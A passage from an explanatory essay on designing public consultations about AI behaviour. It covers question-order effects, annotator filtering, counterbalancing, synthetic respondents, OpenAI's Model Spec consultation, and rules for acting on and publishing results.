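To measure framing consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues used Li and colleagues' PluriHarms dataset. They found only three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

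The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

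inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of the person's ratings in random sets of the same size.

A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. If the ratio is near 1, the theme makes no difference to the ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew random groups of five from the more consistent half, the less consistent half, and all annotators. They counted a prompt as harmful if most of the group rated it above the midpoint of the scale.

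The published figures do not quite match. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators were kept, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones were. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%. Adding the 11 gives 18.7%, close to the headline figure, but those 11 changes came from removing the more consistent annotators. The paper also states that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points. That is the difference between the two halves of the annotators, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

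Even a change in 11% of verdicts would be substantial, but the ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, with many in between. Someone who judges each prompt on its details would give widely different ratings within a theme and could get a ratio near 1, while someone who rates everything about children at 95 and everything about finance at 20 would get a ratio near 0. The filter may therefore remove careful people and keep those who react to the topic.

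This is more worrying because the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that ordinary averages give too much weight to unstable and permissive judgements. But if some of those judgements came from people who noticed that a prompt about a dangerous subject was harmless, removing those judgements would make the result stricter without making it more accurate.

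Filtering could also exclude people who are undecided or who understand the question differently. That is a serious problem in a public consultation, because being torn between caution and helpfulness is a view the organisers ought to hear. Li and colleagues treat disagreement in their data as information about how people see harm, not as noise to remove.

Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate much of this objection. They recommend exclusion mainly for responses that show no sign of a preference, and accept that preferences formed on the spot can still carry useful information. If someone chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts, for example, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference. They also advise offering an "unsure" option without penalising people who use it, and reviewing cases individually before excluding anyone. They concede that their checks cannot detect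 when people interpret a question differently. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent, and researchers would need interviews or comparisons between groups to discover the misunderstanding. They say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better models.

These recommendations are sensible, but the filter behind the 18.6% figure did not follow them. It split all annotators at the median, regardless of why they were inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of annotators can change a verdict, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdict is closer to what people want.

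Most consultations could not reliably apply even the simplest check to individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the items and say that a reliable score needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. To meet both conditions, each participant would have to rate at least about 190 items. Participants in the Anthropic consultation voted on about 38 statements each, enough for two or three repeats at the recommended rate.

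## Designing a process whose results can support a decision

Organisers have more options before they collect answers than afterwards. They can vary the order of the questions, separate them with other material, or give different tasks to different people. Most of these choices take extra time or need a larger sample, and none removes every influence on the answers.

### Random and counterbalanced orders

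The easiest remedy is to have the software shuffle the questions for each participant. Neither of two rival questions then gains an advantage from its position, as with the Polis statements on individual liberty and the common good.

Randomizing the order leaves each person's answers as open to influence as before. Someone who reads the liberty statement first still judges the other one with it in mind, and randomizing only ensures that someone else does the opposite. These effects cancel out in the average only if the two orders push answers in opposite directions. In the invented example from the last two sections, asking the harm question first raised support from 50% to 65% for refusing advice on doses. If a random half of participants see that question first, the average is 57.5%, so half of the shift remains.

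Shuffling a longer questionnaire dilutes any influence that lasts for just one question. With ten questions, any given question comes immediately before any particular other question for only one participant in ten. Shuffling also makes the questionnaire jump between subjects, which can make it harder to follow. Organisers can avoid some of this by keeping related questions together and shuffling the groups, but questions within a group will still be next to others on the same subject.

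If there are only a few questions, organisers can choose a small set of orders in advance instead of leaving it to chance. This is counterbalancing. For four questions, A to D, four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Across the four orders, every question appears once in each position and comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. With 1,000 participants, 250 people answer in each order, so organisers can compare the orders directly. Full shuffling would spread the same people over 24 orders, with about 42 in each. The four orders do not capture the combined effect of several questions. For example, nobody answers A, B and C in direct succession, so organisers cannot tell how answering A and then B affects the answer to C immediately afterwards. On a platform with hundreds of statements, counterbalancing is impractical and organisers have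 to rely on shuffling.

### A common opening, or a gap

When a decision depends mainly on one question, it makes sense to ask everyone that question first. Nothing else in the questionnaire can then affect the answers, although the invitation and instructions still can. But only one question can come first, and it becomes part of the context for all the others. Organisers who want unprimed answers to five questions need five random groups, each with a different opening question. A sample of 1,000 then gives 200 unprimed answers per question, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for the whole sample.

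Another option is to put unrelated questions between two that might influence each other. Evidence from general survey research is mixed. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, the inflation questions had no visible effect when other questions separated them. But Gallup's political questions still affected people's satisfaction with their standard of living about 16 questions later.

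Gallup nearly closed the gap on its ladder question by asking about satisfaction with personal life just beforehand. That question probably worked by turning people's attention from politics to their own lives, so it was hardly neutral, and it might have biased the answers to a different question. In a consultation on AI, even a question about how often people use their phones could bring relevant experiences to mind. Ten extra questions at 15 seconds each would also take a sample of 1,000 people about 42 hours in total, and would leave everyone a little more tired by the end.

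### Answering before seeing examples, and dividing up the tasks

Organisers can ask people what they think before showing them any examples or other people's views. A participant might first write down how an assistant should respond to someone describing chest pain, and only then read the seed statements. The first answer shows what occurs to people without help.

Some of the answers people give before reading anyone else's statements will be poor. In the pilots for the Anthropic consultation, participants without seed statements were often confused about the task. People may also feel committed to what they wrote first, which would make them less open to good ideas from others. A sensible compromise is to collect one answer before participants read other statements and another after, and to publish both. Organisers can then see which ideas came up unprompted and which ones people adopted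 after reading.

The most thorough way to stop one task from affecting another is to give the tasks to different people. In OpenAI's study, the same participants ranked responses, explained their rankings and rated criteria. The study could instead have randomly assigned a third of them to rank responses, a third to rate the criteria, and a third to write their own criteria.

Giving each task to a separate group would remove any effect of ranking on the later ratings, but each task would have a third as many people. The 17 or so participants who reviewed each prompt in the CoVal data would become five or six per task. To keep 17, the organisers would have to recruit three times as many people or use a third of the prompts. They also could no longer compare a person's ranking with that person's criteria to see whether the criteria explain the ranking. It may be better to separate the tasks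 for only part of the sample and use that part to check for an effect.

### Separating a questionnaire's effect from a discussion's

A deliberative forum usually asks the same questions before and after the discussion, and the first questionnaire can change how people respond to what they hear. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that separates the effect of the first questionnaire from the effect of the discussion. It randomly assigns people to four groups. One group only answers the first questionnaire, one only takes part in the discussion, one does both and one does neither. All four groups then answer the final questionnaire.

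Suppose they rate a proposal to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), with these invented results:

| First questionnaire | Discussion | Average rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.0 |
| Yes | No | 5.2 |
| No | Yes | 4.6 |
| No | No | 5.0 |

The discussion lowered the rating by 0.4 of a point (5.0 − 4.6) among people who had not answered the first questionnaire, and by 1.2 points (5.2 − 4.0) among those who had. The extra 0.8-point drop comes from the combination of questionnaire and discussion. The questionnaire alone raised the rating by 0.2. Perhaps people who had already rated the proposal listened more closely when someone criticised it.

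The Meta forum had groups like those in the first two rows, both of which had answered the first questionnaire. Organisers with only those two groups would report an effect of 1.2 points, three times the effect the discussion would have on people who had not answered that questionnaire.

This design needs many participants. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points and each group has 400 people, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 3 × √(2/400), or 0.21 of a point. The standard error of the extra 0.8 is 3 × √(4/400), or 0.30, because it depends on all four averages. Measuring it as precisely as the difference between two groups would take four groups of 800 instead of two groups of 400. That is four times as many people, and half of them would have to attend a discussion.

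People who skip the first questionnaire leave no record of their starting opinions, so organisers have to assume that random assignment made the groups alike. This assumption is weaker if many of those invited don't attend. Organisers can help by assigning people only after they have agreed to attend, and by paying those in the groups without a discussion enough to keep them in the study.

### Showing the whole set in advance

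Order matters partly because people don't know what is coming. Someone asked whether an assistant should refuse to give advice on doses may answer differently after learning that the next question is about patients who cannot reach a doctor. With advance disclosure, participants read all the questions before answering any, although the questions still influence one another.

Most of the evidence comes from environmental valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for things such as cleaner water. Bateman and colleagues (2004), in *On visible choice sets and scope sensitivity*, asked about a series of improvements, each of which included the one before. When people saw the improvements one at a time, their valuations depended on whether they started with the smallest or the largest. The starting point mattered much less when they had seen the whole list beforehand.

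*Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day et al., 2012) reports a large experiment on tap water quality in which participants made a series of choices between options. Showing some participants all the choices beforehand changed the pattern of the order effects but did not remove them.

Lombrozo's trolley experiment in moral psychology was a small test of the same idea. Participants read both stories before rating either, and the order still changed their ratings. Advance disclosure seems worth trying, but organisers should also randomise the order in both the preview and the questionnaire.

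Showing participants the questions in advance suits some consultations better than others. A participant can read eight questions beforehand, but not 275 statements, many of which other participants have yet to write. A preview can also reveal what the organisers are interested in, for example if six of the eight questions are about harm.

### Letting people revise

Organisers can also let people answer in one context, show them the other, and ask which answer they stand by. In the invented example, participants who started with the question about doses would then read the harm question. Those who started with the harm question would read a short note that other people had answered without seeing it. Both groups would then reconsider their answers.

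At the start, 65% of the group that saw the harm question favour refusal, compared with 50% of the other group. If both groups end near 50%, people who saw the harm question have mostly decided that it misled them. If both end near 65%, they have mostly decided that it raised something important. If the groups stay 15 points apart, the exercise has not resolved the difference, and the organisers have to report both figures.

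The closest evidence comes from experiments on gambles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a principle they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them make changes. Many people revised their choices to fit the principle. But in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky found that most people who had broken a principle kept their choices even after reading an argument for the principle.

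Asking people beforehand which principles they accept may explain some of the difference, since it gives them a reason to be consistent. Neither experiment was about question order, so organisers can't use them to predict how many participants in an AI consultation would revise their answers, or in which direction.

Telling people "Your answers are inconsistent" encourages them to change something whether or not they see a reason to. Organisers should instead say "Some people answer this differently after thinking about harm, and some don't", which puts less pressure on them. The software must also show people their real first answer, since participants in Wu's experiment rarely objected when theirs was swapped for another.

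### Could someone exploit the order?

An organiser who wants a particular result could choose an order that favours it. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, examined this risk in voting advice applications, which ask people about political issues and recommend the candidates or parties whose answers are closest to their own. They looked for ways to increase a party's share of the top recommendations, using data from Smartvote, a Swiss service that about a fifth of eligible voters used in 2023.

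Researchers studying Smartvote warn that a dishonest operator could easily exploit question order, because earlier questions can carry more weight, influence later answers or leave people too tired to finish. They simulated only the last of these effects. Smartvote's full questionnaire has 75 questions, and the share of users who answer falls from about 96% at the start to about 87% at the end. For each party, they moved its most favourable questions to the front and then deleted some of the later answers to match that decline.

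Manipulating the order raised a party's share of recommendations by at most 6%, which would take it from 10% to 10.6%. The operator could raise that share by up to 105% by changing the formula that matches voters to candidates, and whoever writes the questions could raise it by up to 261% by picking those that suit one party. Berdoz and colleagues rate both the likelihood and the impact of manipulating the order as low.

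That rating may be too lenient, because the simulation left the remaining answers unchanged. Putting a frightening question first could change how people answer the later ones, and the 6% doesn't measure that effect. The finding that question selection had such a large effect is still useful. An AI consultation that asked its questions in random order could still be badly biased if nine of the ten were about the dangers of chatbots.

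Berdoz and colleagues recommend random order for voting advice. They argue that users could still reproduce their results, because the matching formula ignores the order of the answers. This is true if people give the same answers each time, but a voter whose answers change with the order could take the test twice and get different advice. Random order would prevent an operator from systematically favouring one party, but each voter's recommendation would still depend partly on chance.

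Software can also choose the question order for a legitimate purpose, such as shortening a questionnaire. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that asks the questions that reveal most about a person and predicts the other answers. In an experiment with a Facebook survey, this method gave better predictions than a random order or one designed by experts. The paper also reports that predictions can improve when the statistical model allows for order effects, which suggests that the order had some effect on people's answers.

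In one version of the method, the next question depends on the person's earlier answers. People with different opinions would then answer the same question in different contexts, and organisers could not tell whether their answers differed because of their opinions or because of the questions that came before. Weighting cannot correct this if the software never shows some people a question in a particular context. A consultation that uses such software should show the questions in random order to a randomly chosen part of its sample.

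### Models that stand in for people

AI models could take over some of participants' work. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a system in which an AI agent interviews a person about a policy question and then represents that person in a written discussion with other agents. Another model drafts the policy and revises it after each round. Interviewing everyone separately before the discussion is meant to keep the first speaker from framing the issue for the others.

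In one study, researchers ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. They randomly assigned the speaking order and measured how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person had wanted. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did agents instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative.

A random speaking order gives everyone the same chance of a late turn, but when a single discussion decides a policy, the person whose agent speaks first is still at a disadvantage. Rotating the order between rounds would be fairer, although the last speaker in the final round might keep an advantage.

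The researchers also had 746 people try the system. Participants preferred it to giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. On average, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two alternatives and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The other members of the discussion were always AI agents, so the study did not compare the system with a forum of real people. Participants also changed their own policy views more when they joined in than when an agent represented them, so an agent may keep defending an opinion that the person it represents would have changed by taking part.

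Surveys can use simulated respondents instead of interviewing people. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two AI models each answer a survey as about 8,000 invented Koreans. The questions covered use of digital and AI services and attitudes to technology. Compared with a national survey, the models' estimates were wrong by 14 to 19 percentage points on average.

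The models had answered every question in a single session and in a fixed order, so the researchers shuffled the questions for one model to check whether order mattered. That model still underestimated how many people watched short videos. Even if shuffling removes an order effect, it cannot correct errors in how a model represents the population.

Adjusting the simulated answers with 30% of the real data cut the average error within age and sex groups to between 4 and 5 points, but using those real answers alone gave an error of 3.6 points. Kim and Cho conclude that simulated panels are no substitute for surveys. None of their questions asked how AI should behave, and opinions on that could be easier or harder to imitate.

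Order effects measured in a model may not predict those in people, even though a model, unlike a person, can answer in one order and then in another with no memory of the first attempt. Many human order effects depend on how people connect one question with another, and there is reason to doubt that models reproduce those connections. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the World Values Survey on 193 questions. Neither instructing a model to answer as a member of a group nor training it on text from that group reproduced the correlations between the group's answers to different questions.

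Training the models brought their answers to individual questions closer to human answers, but giving them instructions reproduced the connections between answers slightly better. A model could therefore be accurate on each question and still predict the wrong order effect. The main model in the study dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better. For now, simulated respondents are most useful before a pilot, for finding questions that are easy to misread.

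### What OpenAI did with its results

Even a well-designed survey changes nothing until other people judge its results. In its 2025 study, OpenAI had an AI model apply the existing Model Spec to rank the same responses that participants ranked. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers and a separate automated procedure then drafted proposals to address the largest disagreements. Internal reviewers weighed these proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not show.

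OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives examples of the outcome. In one, OpenAI clarified its text on persuasive political content. The old text allowed "general" content of this kind as long as it did not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new text keeps that condition but specifies a broad or unspecified audience, and adds that the same rule applies to any politician, party or issue.

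Many participants also wanted the models to produce political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI turned this down because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that proposal until it had done more work on safeguards.

OpenAI's other rules are consistent with the decision on political content. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits campaign messages tailored to individuals or segments of the public for distribution, even if a human reviews them first.

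Order effects probably made little difference to these decisions. A few more points of support would hardly have outweighed the worry about political targeting, and the adopted change clarified a principle that OpenAI already held. Order effects could have mattered earlier, when the researchers looked for the largest disagreements. If the sequence of prompts or tasks made a disagreement look smaller than it was, there may have been no proposal about it for the review to consider.

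OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. Someone who ranked a one-sided campaign speech first might have liked its style without wanting a general rule that permits such speeches. OpenAI says that finding out would require going back to people and asking about the proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

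That check would be fairly easy to run, because it needs only a few questions for each proposal. Organisers could ask some of the original participants and a new random sample, showing half of each group the wording before the examples and the other half the examples first. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment, so OpenAI could add this step to a later round.

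### A rule for acting on the results

Organisers can decide in advance how they will respond if order matters. One cautious rule is to act only if support exceeds a threshold in every order they test. Suppose a company will make its assistant refuse to give advice on doses if more than 55% of the public supports this. In the invented example, support averages 57.5% over the two orders, which is above the threshold. But it is only 50% in the neutral context, so the company does not act under the cautious rule.

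The company needs enough people in each order to notice a shift that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no shift, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5×0.5 + 0.6×0.4) / 0.1²,

or about 385 people per order. The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Two orders take 770 people. Detecting a shift of 5 points, from 55% to 60%, would take about 1,530 people per order.

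With 385 people in each order, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a company that wants to be confident that support exceeds 55% should require about 60% in both orders. If true support is 60% in both, each result has a roughly even chance of reaching that level, and both will reach it only about a quarter of the time. If true support is 65% in both, both results will reach it about 96% of the time.

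Each additional order makes the rule harder to pass. With four orders and true support of 60% in each, its chance of passing falls to about one in 16. A company could block a rule it didn't want by adding alarming or reassuring introductions until one of them brought support below the threshold, or help a rule it wanted by testing only favourable introductions. The company should therefore choose the orders before seeing any results. It could also ask a supporter and an opponent of the rule to nominate one order each, which would make it harder for either side to complain afterwards.

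One objection to this rule is that it favours the status quo. In the example, between 50% and 65% of people want the assistant to refuse and between 35% and 50% want it to give advice, so neither policy clears 55% in both orders. Two companies that got these same answers from the same public would each keep their existing policy, even if one company's assistant refuses and the other's gives advice. The existing policy may never have been tested. Because people are most easily influenced on unfamiliar questions, the rule would also tend to block changes on the issues where a company's first policy was little more than a guess.

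The company can still make a change that fails the test, but it cannot use the survey to claim that the public wants the change. It may have other good reasons to act, such as evidence that patients are coming to harm, and it can say so. It can also put its existing policy through the same test. If both policies fail, the company should treat the question as open and might run a limited trial, let users choose, or hold a longer deliberation.

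This answers the objection for claims about public opinion, but someone still has to choose what the assistant does in the meantime. The threshold should therefore depend on how serious a mistake would be. For a default setting that the company could reverse next month, a bare majority in every order may be enough. For a rule that could stop people from getting urgent medical information, or that the company could not easily undo, a higher threshold is worth the delay.

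### What to publish

Outsiders cannot judge whether order affected a result unless they know what participants saw and when. A report on a consultation should include:

- the invitation, screening questions, instructions, examples and questions, in the order in which participants met them;
- how the order varied between participants, with the sequence that each person saw recorded in the data;
- the selection rule, if software chose which items to show, and the probability of each selection;
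- the results for each order, with sample sizes and margins of error, even where there was no clear difference;
- the smallest shift that the study could reliably have detected;
- the threshold and decision rule, with the date on which the organisers fixed them;
- how the organisers merged, reworded or removed participants' contributions;
- which answers came from people and which from AI models;
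- which proposals the organisers adopted, deferred or rejected, with reasons;
- whether participants saw the final wording, and what they thought of it.

Most of this takes little extra work, because organisers already have the questionnaire and the software can record the sequence. Privacy is the main difficulty. A long and unusual sequence of answers can identify someone, particularly alongside their age and country, so organisers may have to publish the sequences without personal details or give researchers controlled access. They should also publish the questionnaire before the consultation starts, unless participants might read it first, in which case they can deposit a dated copy with an independent archive and release it with the results.
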